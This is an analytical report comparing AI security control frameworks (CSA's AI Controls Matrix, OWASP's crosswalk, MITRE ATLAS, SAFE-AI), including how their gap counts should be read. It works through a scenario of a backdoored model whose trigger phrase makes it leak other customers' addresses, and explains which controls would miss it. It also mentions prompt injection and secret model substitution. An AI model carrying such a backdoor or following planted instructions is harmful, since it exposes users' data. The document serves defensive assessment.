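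Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* lists the matrix's 18 domains. Seventeen come from the older catalogue: audit and assurance; application and interface security; business continuity; change control; cryptography and key management; datacenter security; data security and privacy; governance, risk and compliance; human resources; identity and access management; interoperability; infrastructure security; logging and monitoring; incident management; supply chain; threat and vulnerability management; and endpoint management. The eighteenth, Model Security, is specific to AI. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* presents Model Security as new in version 1.1, but Bregkou dates it to version 1.0.

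Much of the matrix therefore covers security that any cloud service needs, such as locks on a datacenter. A framework written only about AI need not include these controls, but each one it omits appears as a gap in a comparison of the two.

The matrix also relates its controls to nine categories of AI threat, as ReversingLabs explains. They match a taxonomy of threats to language models that the Cloud Security Alliance (2024) published earlier:

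1. model manipulation
2. data poisoning
3. sensitive data disclosure
4. model theft
5. model failure or malfunctioning
6. insecure supply chain
7. insecure apps or plugins
8. denial of service
9. loss of governance or compliance

Excessive agency, third on OWASP's 2026 list, has no category of its own. Someone seeking controls against the unwanted refund would have to look under model manipulation, because a planted instruction triggered it, or insecure apps and plugins, because the assistant issued it through another system. Looking under model manipulation would probably lead to controls on what the model reads rather than a cap on refunds.

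The release also includes a questionnaire of 320 questions, which a company can answer about itself or send to a supplier. There are more questions than controls, so some controls have several questions. A supplier's share of "yes" answers is not the same as the share of controls it meets, because a control with three questions counts three times.

### The Model Security domain

The matrix divides responsibility among five roles. Model providers train models, orchestrated service providers run platforms that connect models to other systems, and application providers build products on top. AI customers use the results, and cloud service providers supply the infrastructure. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) give the text of each control and list the roles that share responsibility for it.

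| Control | What it requires | Roles that the guidelines name |
|---|---|---|
| MDS-01 Training Pipeline Security | Secure the training pipeline | Model, cloud |
| MDS-02 Model Artifact Scanning | Scan model files for vulnerabilities and attacks at each handover | Model, application |
| MDS-03 Model Documentation | Run a process for documenting models | Model, application |
| MDS-04 Model Documentation Requirements | Set a minimum content for the documents | Model |
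| MDS-05 Model Documentation Validation | Check that the documents match the current model | Model, orchestrated service, application |
| MDS-06 Adversarial Attack Analysis | Assess the attacks that each model faces | Model, application |
| MDS-07 Model Hardening | Make the model more resistant to those attacks | Model |
| MDS-08 Model Integrity Checks | Compare hashes to detect unauthorized changes | Model, orchestrated service, application |
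| MDS-09 Model Signing | Sign models and verify the signatures | Model, orchestrated service, application, cloud |
| MDS-10 Continuous Monitoring | Watch for sudden shifts in performance | Model, application |
| MDS-11 Model Failure | Plan for failures of the model and its servers | All five |
| MDS-12 Open Model Risk Assessment | Evaluate the risks of open models | Orchestrated service, application, customer |
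| MDS-13 Secure Model Format | Store models in formats that resist hidden code | Model, orchestrated service, application |

On this list, model providers have a part in 12 of the 13 controls, application providers in 10, and AI customers in 2. The company with the customer-service assistant is an application provider if it rents its model. It can't harden a model whose weights it doesn't hold, so counting MDS-07 against it would make little sense. The company should calculate any percentage it reports using only the controls that apply to its role.

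Bregkou lists protection of model weights as a subject of this domain. The closest controls, MDS-08 and MDS-09, detect altered or substituted weights. None of the domain's 13 specifications mentions theft or copying, although a team could cover extraction through repeated queries under MDS-06 and MDS-07 if it listed that as an attack. In its guidelines for the incident management domain, the Cloud Security Alliance tells model providers to define model theft as an incident category, keep records of attempts and notify customers. These measures start after someone has tried to take the model. To prevent copying, a provider has to use controls from the general domains on access and cryptography. RAND, by contrast, lists a control that requires organizations to encrypt model weights and restrict access to authorized staff.

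### One control across the columns

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025) lists five attributes recorded in the spreadsheet for each control, and further columns hold the mappings. The table below applies the headings to MDS-08, a control under which providers compare cryptographic hashes of model checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) at least once a year, depending on risk, and whenever a checkpoint changes hands. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file is altered. The entries are based on the control's published text, and the Alliance's own tags may differ.

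| Column | What it records | MDS-08 |
|---|---|---|
| Control type | Whether the control is for AI only or for cloud services too | AI only, since it concerns model checkpoints |
| Applicability and ownership | Which roles have to act | Model, orchestrated service and application providers |
| Architectural relevance | Which parts of the technical system it affects | Storage for checkpoints, and the test and production systems that load them |
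| LLM lifecycle relevance | At which stages it applies, from preparation to retirement | From the first saved checkpoint onwards, especially at handovers |
| Threat category | Which of the nine threats it addresses | Model manipulation, and insecure supply chain if the model comes from outside |
| Framework mappings | Whether another framework has a counterpart | For ISO/IEC 42001 by itself, probably a partial one, since the standard sets objectives without prescribing hashes |

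Tagging MDS-08 for model theft would be a mistake, because copying the weights leaves the original file and its hash unchanged, so the check would still pass. The tags also omit how often the check happens. If the model doesn't change hands, a provider could meet MDS-08 with one comparison a year, and an intruder who altered the weights the day after a check might go unnoticed for most of a year. MDS-09 closes much of that gap by requiring a signature check every time a provider loads the model from storage. A comparison between MDS-08 and another framework therefore needs to cover how often checks are required as well as their topic.

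### The counts and their direction

The Alliance grades each of the 247 controls as "no gap", "partial gap" or "full gap" for each framework. Two of the five frameworks, AIC4 and AIUC-1, are new to this comparison. AIC4 is a catalogue of criteria for AI cloud services from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). ReversingLabs takes BSI to mean the British Standards Institution. AIUC-1 is a certification for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents, and the Alliance used its edition for the second quarter of 2026.

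The first three columns of figures are Bregkou's, and so is the rating. The two percentages are recalculations from her counts.

| Framework | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap | Coverage if partial matches fail | Coverage if partial matches count | Alliance's alignment rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4 | 210 | 34 | 3 | 85% | 99% | Highest (5 stars) |
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | 145 | 97 | 5 | 59% | 98% | High (4 stars) |
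| AIUC-1 (Q2 2026) | 70 | 73 | 104 | 28% | 58% | High (4 stars) |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 | 20% | 66% | Moderate (3 stars) |
| NIST AI RMF with AI 600-1 | 18 | 119 | 110 | 7% | 55% | Lower (2 stars) |

Each row adds up to 247, the number of controls in the matrix, so the figures measure how much of the matrix each framework matches. The share of each framework that the matrix satisfies could be much higher or lower, and these figures don't show it.

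Several controls in the matrix could match the same ISO requirement. For example, the first control in each of the audit, incident management and supply chain domains requires a company to "establish, document, approve, communicate, apply, evaluate and maintain" policies and procedures. One broad ISO requirement for documented policies could match all three. These would count as three of the 145 matches but cover only one ISO requirement. In principle, the 145 matches could all be to a small part of the ISO standard, and the rest would have no counterpart in the matrix.

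The direction is easier to confuse because the Alliance has used "full" in opposite senses. Its draft ISO mapping, released for comment in 2025, described results as "full, partial, or no alignment". In the 2026 table, "full" refers to the gap, so "full alignment" in the draft corresponds to "no gap" in the table. Anyone combining material from the two years has to reverse one set of labels first.

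The direction of the mapping matters most to companies preparing for an audit. The audit firm Schellman presents the mapping as a way to prepare for certification. Its *From Cloud Security to AI Assurance* (2025) recommends checking which of the matrix's controls a company has in place and using the results to find gaps against both documents. The matrix may well help with that, since its controls are more concrete than ISO's. But a company that had implemented all 247 controls could not conclude that it was 59% or 98% ready for the audit. To estimate its readiness, it would have to start from ISO's clauses and Annex A controls and look for a counterpart to each in the matrix. Tripwire reported after the first release that a reverse mapping to identify gaps was coming, but Bregkou's account of version 1.1 gives no counts in that direction.

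The published direction of the mapping does suit the company with the ISO certificate if its customer sends the matrix's questionnaire. The mapping gives the company a starting list of the matrix's controls that its ISO work does not cover. The company still has to check that list against its own statement of applicability, because the Alliance compared the matrix with the whole standard.

### Partial matches

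The two percentages for NIST differ by 48 points because the Alliance graded 119 controls as partial gaps. The difference is 45 points for the EU AI Act, 39 for ISO, and only 14 for BSI.

How partial matches are scored can also change which framework ranks higher. AIUC-1 is ahead of the EU AI Act if only full matches count and behind it if partial matches count equally. With half a point for each partial match, the two are almost level, at 43.1% and 42.9%. Someone could choose the scoring rule to favor either one, so anyone who publishes such a figure should fix the rule before looking at the results.

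The grade doesn't show how much of a control is missing, and no scoring rule can make up for that. Suppose that one framework requires hash checks on models but sets no interval, and another requires only that companies "protect AI assets from tampering". Both would be partial gaps against MDS-08, but a company following the first would only have to add an interval to its procedure, while a company following the second would have to build the procedure. In set theory mapping, a partial gap could be a subset of the control or merely an intersection with it. The draft ISO mapping included interpretive notes for some controls, and users who need to know what remains to be done should read such notes before relying on any count.

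The NIST row is also hard to interpret because it combines two documents. Version 1 of the matrix came with a mapping to AI 600-1, the generative AI profile, and version 1.1 merges that profile with the AI RMF. Someone who uses only the AI RMF can't tell from the total which of the 18 full matches depend on the profile. The figure for the AI RMF alone is at most 7%.

### Changing the denominator

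Bregkou explains that 97 of the 104 full gaps in AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, involve controls for general company infrastructure, such as physical security, staff, endpoint devices, business continuity and interoperability. AIUC-1 leaves these to ISO 27001, its privacy extension ISO 27701, and SOC 2, an audit report on a service provider's controls. This deferral affects how the gaps should be counted, whether or not it works in practice.

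| What the figure measures | Full matches only | With partial matches |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 alone, against all 247 controls | 70 of 247 (28%) | 143 of 247 (58%) |
| AIUC-1 alone, against the 150 controls that remain without the 97 | 70 of 150 (47%) | 143 of 150 (95%) |
| AIUC-1 with its companion standards, against all 247 controls, if the companions fully match the 97 | 167 of 247 (68%) | 240 of 247 (97%) |

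All six figures come from the same grading. The first row suits a buyer who has seen only an AIUC-1 certificate. The second is a fairer judgement of AIUC-1 itself, because it leaves out subjects the certification doesn't attempt to cover. The third applies to a company that holds the other certificates, but only if those standards match all 97 controls, which Bregkou's counts don't establish.

The second row is biased in favour of AIUC-1 because it removes infrastructure controls only where AIUC-1 had no match for them, which can raise its percentage but never lower it. If AIUC-1 partly matched a few other controls on staff or business continuity, those stay in and count in its favour. A fairer method would be to choose the out-of-scope domains before grading anything, and then drop every control in them, matched or not.

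Deciding which gaps are deliberate also takes judgement. Bregkou describes the remaining seven as genuine AI-specific additions and names five:

- a control against prompt injection (AIS-15)
- secure model formats (MDS-13)
- the relevance of training data (DSP-24)
- tests of AI incident response (SEF-04)
- an inventory of a service's components (STA-09)

SEF-04's specification only requires companies to test their incident response plans at planned intervals or after significant changes. It doesn't mention AI, so a mapper could reasonably have put it with the general controls that AIUC-1 leaves to others. That would change the split from 97 and 7 to 98 and 6.

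AIS-15 matters more to the customer who asked about prompt injection. Bregkou says the matrix adds prompt injection "as a positive control", by which she probably means a required defence rather than a test. The recalculated 95% weights every control equally for convenience, but one missing control can matter more to a particular system than fifty that are present. A reader who looked only at that figure would not know that AIS-15 was in the missing 5%.

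### Whether the ISO row counts other ISO standards

Bregkou's table labels the ISO row "ISO/IEC 42001: 2023" and mentions no other standard. The draft from the year before was broader. In *AICM to ISO 42001 Mapping* (2025), the Cloud Security Alliance asked for comments on a comparison with ISO 42001 "complemented by ISO 27001 and 27002". ISO 27002 gives guidance on the controls in ISO 27001, including those for physical security and cryptography.

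The counts strongly suggest that version 1.1 still relies on these companions. ISO/IEC 42001 is about managing AI and contains little on the infrastructure subjects that AIUC-1 leaves to other standards. If it fully matched none of those 97 controls, all 145 of its full matches would have to be among the remaining 150. It would then fully match 97% of them, including at least eight of the 13 Model Security controls. That is hard to believe, because Bregkou describes the standard as setting high-level objectives and leaving the matrix to specify how to carry them out. Even if it fully matched 20 of the 97 through its requirements on competence and internal audit, it would still have to fully match 125 of the other 150, or 83%.

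If the row does include the companions, 59% is the coverage of three standards used together. A company that is certified to ISO/IEC 42001 but has done no work on ISO 27001 can't claim that coverage. The figure for ISO/IEC 42001 alone depends on how many of the 145 matches need the companions. If only the 97 infrastructure controls did, 48 full matches would be left, or 19% of the matrix. This is an illustration, not an estimate, but it shows that ISO's coverage could drop from well above AIUC-1's to below it.

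The rows would also follow different rules, because the ISO row would get credit for its companions while the AIUC-1 row gets none for the standards it explicitly refers users to. With the same treatment, AIUC-1 might reach the 68% in the last row of the table above, more than ISO's 59%. The BSI row may need a similar check, since Bregkou's advice there is for organizations certified against AIC4 "(or C5)", and C5 is the German office's general cloud security catalogue.

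A user can resolve this from the mapping files. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM Machine Readable Bundle (JSON/YAML/OSCAL)* (2026), released on 4 August, includes the mappings in formats that a short script can read. The user would take the 145 controls with no gap, set aside those that refer only to ISO 27001 or 27002, and count the rest. Controls that cite ISO/IEC 42001 as well as ISO 27001 or 27002 need a second look, because ISO/IEC 42001 alone might be only a partial match. People who build their own crosswalks can spare their readers this work by naming the exact document and clause in every cell.

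### What the ratings add

Bregkou's ratings can't be a simple function of the counts. AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 both get "High", although ISO/IEC 42001 has more than twice as many full matches. The EU AI Act has fewer controls with no counterpart than AIUC-1 does (85 against 104) but gets only "Moderate".

Her explanation for AIUC-1 is that it is similar in kind to the matrix. AIUC-1 has no full gaps in threat and vulnerability management and covers application security, data security and model security well. Nearly all of its full gaps are subjects it deliberately leaves out. A reader who saw only the 28% would miss this, so separate figures for each domain would be more useful. An agent developer cares a great deal about application security and may not care at all about datacenters that belong to someone else, but a single rating merges the two.

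The same reasoning doesn't obviously apply to NIST, whose frameworks get the lowest rating even though Bregkou says that NIST also leaves infrastructure to other documents. The low rating may still be justified, because removing all 110 of NIST's full gaps from the list would raise its full matches to only 13% (18 of 137), compared with 47% for AIUC-1 after the same kind of adjustment. But Bregkou publishes no rule for turning counts and reasons into star ratings, so readers can't check whether this is why the ratings differ.

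The Alliance also has a connection with AIUC-1. On 30 June 2026, two weeks before Bregkou's table appeared, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that it was adding AIUC-1 certification to its public registry of providers. This connection is a good reason to quote the counts rather than the stars, although it doesn't make the rating wrong, and the stated reasons for the rating are sensible.

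### Why the NIST gaps are "by design", and what remains open

Bregkou describes the 45% full-gap figure for NIST as "expected and by design". NIST's AI RMF and AI 600-1 are risk management frameworks that leave infrastructure security to catalogues such as SP 800-53. The matrix includes controls for datacenters, key management, business continuity and interoperability, which NIST chose not to put in those two frameworks. She makes a similar point about the EU AI Act, which sets duties on matters like transparency and human oversight without prescribing how to secure servers.

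The AI RMF's low figure of 7% isn't a mark against NIST, because a framework made up of outcomes will rarely match a specific control in full.

Her reply explains the actual numbers less well. She counts the deliberate omissions for AIUC-1 but not for NIST. If NIST omits the same 97 infrastructure controls as AIUC-1, another 13 full gaps need a different explanation. They might be specific AI measures, like the seven that AIUC-1 lacks, and an organization that relies on NIST would want to know which ones. Her reply would also have sounded just as convincing if the figure had been 25% or 65%, so it gives little assurance that anyone has checked the actual figure.

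The 119 partial gaps are a larger group, and a division of labour between documents explains them less well, because NIST evidently addresses those subjects to some extent. An organization that follows the AI RMF has done part of the work on each subject and has to find out which part. The counts cover only what NIST lacks relative to the matrix, so they leave out anything NIST asks for that the matrix lacks.

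A company that follows the AI RMF but has never opened SP 800-53 has the same 110 gaps whether or not NIST intended them. It could start closing them with Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*, which links the controls in an earlier version of the matrix to those in SP 800-53. The document links Account Management (AC-2) to eleven of the matrix's controls, ten of them on identity and access, as expected. But it also links Access Enforcement (AC-3) to MDS-07. If MDS-07 was the same control in the earlier version, that link pairs restricting who may use a system with training a model to resist hostile inputs. Restricting access doesn't stop a permitted user from sending the model a planted instruction, so a company that relied on the link would still have an unhardened model.

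## How to map from threats to controls with OWASP and MITRE ATLAS

A threat-first mapping starts with a list of attacks or vulnerabilities, and the mapper asks which controls work against each one. In a control-to-control mapping, the mapper compares requirements with each other and can finish the table without thinking about an attacker. The link from access enforcement to model hardening, for example, no longer looks plausible once someone names the attack it is meant to stop.

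The two kinds of mapping also find different gaps. Comparing two frameworks shows which items appear in one but not the other, so it can't reveal a threat that both omit. Suppose two control catalogues both require companies to approve their suppliers and keep a software inventory, but neither mentions models trained to misbehave on a secret cue. A crosswalk could match every item without showing that both catalogues lack a control for such models. Comparing each catalogue with a threat list would expose the gap, but only if the list includes that threat.

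### What OWASP's crosswalk records

OWASP's September 2026 crosswalk is a threat-first mapping that starts from 51 vulnerabilities and links them to controls in other frameworks. *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, by Guilherme Junior, who created and leads the project, describes how an earlier edition, version 2.0.0, worked. It had 41 vulnerabilities from three lists: ten from the 2025 Top 10 for LLM Applications, ten from the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, and 21 from a list of data security risks. The September edition has a fourth list and ten more vulnerabilities, so some details may have changed.

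Version 2.0.0 consists of 67 mapping files, each linking one OWASP list to one framework. According to Guilherme Junior, every file shows which of the framework's controls "address" each vulnerability on the list. A row therefore pairs a vulnerability with one or more controls. A script can turn the rows into a gap report for a chosen framework, with notes on each control and a ranked list of actions.

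"Address" is too vague a word for this mapping, because a written policy on prompt injection, a log of suspicious prompts, and a filter that blocks them all address the vulnerability. The policy sets out what the company intends to do, the log helps someone detect an attack, and only the filter prevents one. A table meant to support security decisions should record which of these effects each control has, and under what conditions.

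Parts of the crosswalk contain more than links. One file gives 50 test cases for agents, with pass criteria. Another scores the severity of the ten agentic risks for an agent that people supervise and for one that acts alone. Without supervision, the average score rises by 1.79 points and seven of the ten risks move from "high" to "critical". These are the project's own ratings, not measurements of harm, but they help a company decide which rows to work on first. The project also links 50 incidents to the vulnerabilities, so a user can check whether anyone has exploited or demonstrated a given weakness.

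### How the scoring tool works

The project has a web page where a company can score its coverage. The user ticks the frameworks the company implements, and the tool looks up their mapped controls and displays the gaps. Guilherme Junior doesn't give a formula for the score. It can't be the share of vulnerabilities with a control in at least one ticked framework, because he describes every vulnerability as having controls in all 20 frameworks, so a company that ticked only ISO/IEC 42001 would score 100%. The tool presumably uses a more detailed rule, and anyone who receives a score from a supplier should ask how it was calculated.

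A tick can also credit a company with controls it doesn't have, because two holders of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may tick the same box while running different controls.

The tool labels each result with one of three tiers:

- "Self-assessed" means that the user has only ticked boxes.
- "Partially validated" means that the user has uploaded some results from testing tools.
- "Tool-validated" means that evidence backs at least 20 entries.

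The testing tools, Garak, PyRIT and LAAF, send a model hostile inputs and record what happens. LAAF tests a system in six stages. The project sets a threshold for each stage, probably the highest rate of successful attacks that still counts as a pass. The threshold is 0% for four stages, 5% for injecting instructions and 10% for evading filters. A company that publishes its results against these thresholds gives customers far more information than they can get from a row in a mapping file.

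The top tier is less demanding than its name suggests. In version 2.0.0, the 20 entries required were out of 41, so a "tool-validated" score could depend on ticked boxes for the other 21. The tier also accepts compliance reports as evidence. If these are the gap reports generated by the project's own script, the company would be validating its crosswalk score with the crosswalk's own output. Guilherme Junior lists tests for 11 named entries, although he also gives a larger total of test profiles, so many companies would probably need other evidence to reach 20. A customer should ask which entries the company tested and what the results were, and can ignore the label.

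### OWASP's mapping to AIUC-1

OWASP also publishes a crosswalk between its Top 10 for Agentic Applications and AIUC-1, the certification for AI agents. OWASP describes it as bidirectional. A customer worried about a risk can look up the relevant AIUC-1 requirements, and a developer preparing for certification can look up which risks a requirement should reduce.

Reading a crosswalk in both directions is useful mainly for finding gaps. If a risk maps to no requirement, an agent could pass the certification with that weakness untouched. Requirements that map to no risk are less worrying, because they may address something outside OWASP's ten entries. The published counts for the AI Controls Matrix go in only one direction, so they can't be used to check the other.

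The industry crosswalk has its own AIUC-1 files, which also include the LLM and data security lists. Guilherme Junior reports that, in these files, AIUC-1's data and privacy domain covers more than half of the 21 data security risks. One domain can cover that many risks only if its requirements are broad or the mapper was generous, so a certified company should still expect questions about individual risks.

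### Checking OWASP's list against recorded attacks

A mapping that starts from a list of ten vulnerabilities will miss whatever the list leaves out. *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks* (Ogbanufe and Agrawal, 2026) compares the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications with 52 case studies from MITRE ATLAS to find such omissions. The study uses directed content analysis, which means sorting material into categories set at the start, in this case OWASP's entries. Material that fits no category points to something the list lacks.

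They found "substantial but uneven alignment" and three kinds of gap. The first is that ATLAS has few cases for some of OWASP's categories. A company that built its threat list from ATLAS alone would probably give those categories too little attention. ATLAS collects attacks that somebody noticed or demonstrated and then wrote up, so vulnerabilities with few cases could still be harmful.

The second gap is vulnerabilities specific to one modality (a type of input, such as text, images or sound). OWASP wrote its list for applications built on language models, so some of these omissions are expected, but they matter more as those applications start to accept other inputs. If the customer-service assistant lets customers upload photographs of damaged goods, its owner should also check ATLAS for attacks on image models.

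The third gap is that OWASP's list doesn't cover attackers' preparations. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) reprints an ATLAS matrix with 14 techniques in its two preparatory stages, reconnaissance and resource development. These techniques include searching a victim's websites and publishing a poisoned model for others to download. OWASP's list describes weaknesses in an application, and these activities mostly take place outside it. A company can rarely stop them, but it can use the techniques to decide what to look for when it brings in an outside model.

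Ogbanufe and Agrawal's method finds attacks that are in ATLAS but missing from OWASP's list, and OWASP categories with few attacks in ATLAS. An attack missing from both would not appear in any of their three groups.

### How SAFE-AI selects controls

SAFE-AI is MITRE's method for mapping threats to specific controls in NIST SP 800-53. Kressel and colleagues wrote it for people who secure and assess federal systems and already follow NIST's seven-step Risk Management Framework, which is separate from the AI RMF and much older. SAFE-AI changes three steps (Prepare, Select and Assess) and leaves the other four almost unchanged.

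The core of the method is a table of 40 threats. For each threat, the table describes the concern in prose and lists controls under four parts of the system:

- the environment, meaning infrastructure, networks, computing and storage
- the AI platform, meaning the application, the AI software and the operating system
- the AI model
- the AI data, used for training and tuning

The last two columns give the residual risk (what remains after the controls are in place) and a related ATLAS technique. An organization uses the table as follows.

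1. During Prepare, it finds people with AI expertise, reconsiders how much AI risk it will tolerate and adds the table to its risk assessment. It also checks whether the controls that all its systems share still suit a system with AI in it.
2. During Select, it goes through the threats and picks the controls listed for each part of its system. It adapts them, assigns them to those parts and writes them into the system's security plan.
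3. During Assess, the assessors interview the system's owners with prepared questions for each control. They report the results in the usual way, and the owners fix what failed.

If a third party hosts the model, the organization also has to work out which parts of each control are its own responsibility and which are the provider's.

Across all 40 threats, the method selects 100 controls and enhancements from SP 800-53. Fifteen aren't in any of NIST's baselines, the ready-made sets of controls for systems of low, moderate and high impact. These include Provenance (SR-4) and Signed Components (CM-14), both useful against altered models. Even an agency that applied the high baseline would lack them unless someone had a reason to add them. Starting from threats is a good way to find such reasons, whereas an agency that only compared its baseline with another catalogue might never consider either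 control.

The table's control columns are incomplete. For model poisoning, the prose recommends restricting access, continual testing and a baseline of normal performance, but the only control listed in the row is Supply Chain Controls and Processes (SR-3). An organization that copied only the control columns would miss most of the advice. Some of the ATLAS links are also imprecise. The row on configuration errors cites Active Scanning, which an attacker might use to find an error, but a user can't tell from the identifier whether it refers to the threat, its cause or a step towards it.

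Two rows seem to come from a particular project. The content manipulation row is about Google's DocumentAI product, and the model evasion row includes a warning about forms that bypass "an IRS gatekeeper" (the IRS is the US tax agency). Organizations that don't process tax forms should rewrite these rows before relying on them. Anyone who uses a script to join the table to another also has to convert the control numbers, because Kressel and colleagues write AC-2 as AC-02-00.

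The column on residual risk is the table's best feature because it makes clear that the controls are not a guarantee, and OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance could usefully copy it. For direct prompt injection, for example, Kressel and colleagues list controls on access, monitoring and input validation, then warn that a hostile prompt may not look malicious and may exploit unknown flaws in the model's logic.

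### A tampered model, from threat to control

Suppose the company with the customer-service assistant stops renting a model and downloads a free one from a public hub. An attacker has taken over the publisher's account and replaced the weights. The altered model answers normally until an email contains a certain phrase, and then it replies with other customers' addresses.

Attackers do publish harmful models. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies on the security of rented models, cites a scan of the Hugging Face hub that found 91 malicious models. Those models ran hidden code when someone loaded them, so the scan doesn't measure how many models have a secret trigger in their weights. The review also cites evidence that deliberately trained triggers can survive standard safety training, so the company can't count on further training to remove one.

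The closest entry in OWASP's 2025 list is LLM03 (Supply Chain), and LLM04 (Data and Model Poisoning) also applies. The year matters here too, because the third entry in the 2026 list is Excessive Agency, and someone who looks up "LLM03" there may wrongly choose controls on what an assistant may do.

ATLAS divides the same attack into steps. The attacker first publishes a poisoned model (AML.T0058). When the company installs it, the attacker gets into the product through a supply chain compromise involving a model (AML.T0010.003). The trigger in the weights is a backdoor (AML.T0018) that lets the attacker return at any time. SAFE-AI has a row for each of the last two techniques. The AML.T0010.003 row lists nine controls, all on managing suppliers and supply chains. The AML.T0018 row lists many more, and the table below includes the four most relevant. The effects in the table are judgements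 about this one attack, based on what each control normally involves.

| SP 800-53 control | SAFE-AI row | Effect on this attack | Why the model could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, plan and strategy for supply chain risk (SR-1, SR-2, PM-30) | Supply chain | Documents | An employee can download the file with all three in place |
| Supply Chain Controls and Processes (SR-3) | Supply chain | Prevents, if the process includes a check that the model fails | The process may cover only licences and cost |
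| Provenance (SR-4) | Supply chain | Documents, and later helps find affected products | The record correctly names the real publisher |
| Acquisition Strategies, Tools, and Methods (SR-5) | Supply chain | Prevents downloads from unapproved sources | The company had approved this publisher |
| Supplier Assessments and Reviews (SR-6) | Supply chain | Documents, and may rule out a careless publisher | The review took place before the takeover |
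| Notification Agreements (SR-8) | Supply chain | Detects late, when the publisher sends a warning | The publisher of a free model may have signed no agreement |
| Component Authenticity (SR-11) | Supply chain | Detects a file without the publisher's valid signature | The publisher doesn't sign its models, or the attacker has the key |
| Malicious Code Protection (SI-3) | Backdoor | Detects harmful code in the file | The trigger is in the learned numbers, and the file has no extra code |
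| Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity (SI-7) | Backdoor | Detects changes made after the company's first check | The attacker altered the weights before that check |
| System Monitoring (SI-4) | Backdoor | Detects odd replies once the trigger works | Some addresses have already leaked |
| Penetration Testing (CA-8) | Backdoor | Detects the trigger if a tester happens to use it | The phrase can be almost anything |

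All of these controls "address" a tampered model, but a company could have every one working and still install this model, because the few that might keep it out depend on conditions the company may not meet. In the supply chain row, Kressel and colleagues similarly warn that a trusted source may have been compromised without knowing it, which would make careful sourcing ineffective.

Signature checks offer the best chance of stopping the model before it reaches the product, provided the attacker controls the publisher's account but not its signing key. SAFE-AI assigns SR-11 to the AI platform but not to the model. CM-14, under which a company refuses to install unsigned components, appears in the row on missing updates and patches rather than in either of these rows, and it applies there only to the environment and platform. An assessor who read SAFE-AI strictly could check signatures on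 the software around the model but not on the weights. The AI Controls Matrix is clearer because it has a control specifically for signing models.

A small change to the attack changes which controls work. If the attacker had hidden code in the file, a scanner could find it, and a file format that can't hold code would prevent it. If the attacker had swapped the file during the download, comparing its hash with the publisher's would expose the swap. "Tampered model" is therefore too broad for one row. A mapper should at least separate hidden code, altered weights and files swapped in transit, and grade the controls for each.

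The supply chain row also covers the attack only until the model enters the product. If the company can't reliably detect the trigger, it can still limit the damage by giving the assistant access only to the order of the customer it is answering. Then the altered model has no other customers' addresses to disclose. SAFE-AI lists the control for this, Least Privilege (AC-6), under other threats, so anyone mapping the attack has to follow it through to the harm and collect controls from several rows.

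OWASP's scoring tool would give the company little help with this attack. None of the tests that Guilherme Junior lists by entry covers LLM03, so the company could probably earn the "tool-validated" label without testing anything in its supply chain. The company would also have little research to draw on. Zhou and colleagues found five studies of supply chain attackers among the 120, and none of the 50 defences they examined targeted such attackers.

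### When the customer has no file to check

If the company goes back to renting its model, it loses most of these checks because it never receives the weights. It also faces a different risk, that the provider supplies something other than the model it advertised. Zhou and colleagues include this risk by starting from security goals instead of a list of known attacks. They ask what each party to a rented model service needs, and they arrive at six goals:

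1. model and application confidentiality
2. user and data confidentiality
3. behavioural integrity, meaning that the model follows its provider's policy and respects the priority of the developer's instructions over the user's
4. service integrity
5. availability and cost
6. accountability and provenance

Service integrity is the one they find least covered from the customer's side. It has three conditions. For every request *x* in an agreed set,

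- D(S(x), M(x)) ≤ ε
- c(x) = π(τ(x))
- the model files that the service loads run no undeclared code.

In the first condition, S is the service that answers and M is the model in the contract. D measures how far apart their distributions of possible answers are, and ε is a small allowance for harmless differences, such as running on a different type of chip. A provider breaks this condition if it secretly substitutes a cheaper model. In the second condition, τ is the number of tokens (pieces of text) the service actually processes, π is the published price for that number and c is the bill. A provider breaks the second condition if it overstates the number of tokens. Customers are especially vulnerable to this when a model produces hidden reasoning, because they pay for tokens they never see.

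Zhou and colleagues then compared seven groups of frameworks with the six goals:

- OWASP's 2025 LLM list
- MITRE ATLAS
- two Cloud Security Alliance guides, on threats and on testing agents
- the NIST AI RMF with its generative AI profile
- ISO/IEC 42001
- the EU AI Act
- a set of Chinese rules and a national standard

In this rating, a framework covers a goal if it lists concrete threats or requirements for it, and partly covers the goal if it addresses it only through general governance or a neighbouring category. OWASP and ATLAS partly cover service integrity because their supply chain entries deal with malicious files. No framework in the seven groups requires that customers be able to verify which model answered a request or how many tokens they paid for.

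A crosswalk between any two of these frameworks could not have revealed this, because both would omit it. Zhou and colleagues found it because they took their goals from the relationship between customer and provider. But their rating would be easier to use if they had split the goal, because malicious files, substituted models and false bills are different threats with different remedies. The rating "partly covered" doesn't show that OWASP lists only the first.

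Substitution happens in practice. Zhou and colleagues cite a mid-2024 audit of nine commercial providers that offered Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes. At 11 of 31 endpoints (each one model at one provider), the distribution of answers differed from the one Meta's weights produce. This doesn't prove dishonesty, since a provider may have compressed a model to save money without meaning to mislead anyone, but customers still received a different model from the one Meta published.

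The ratings also differ from OWASP's crosswalk on the goal of availability and cost. Zhou and colleagues judge that the NIST documents don't cover this goal, because NIST doesn't list the abuse of computing resources as a risk. OWASP's crosswalk links every entry in its LLM list to the AI RMF, including Unbounded Consumption, which covers that abuse. They can both be right, because a general instruction to measure and manage risks applies to runaway costs without naming them. That meets OWASP's standard for "addressing" a threat, but not a standard that requires the document to name it. A company that relied on OWASP's link would still have to think of setting a spending limit.

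Zhou and colleagues' framework ratings also need to be checked by someone else. Two of the researchers independently classified a sample of 30 research papers and agreed well, with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, between 0.71 and 0.94. They report no such check for the framework ratings.

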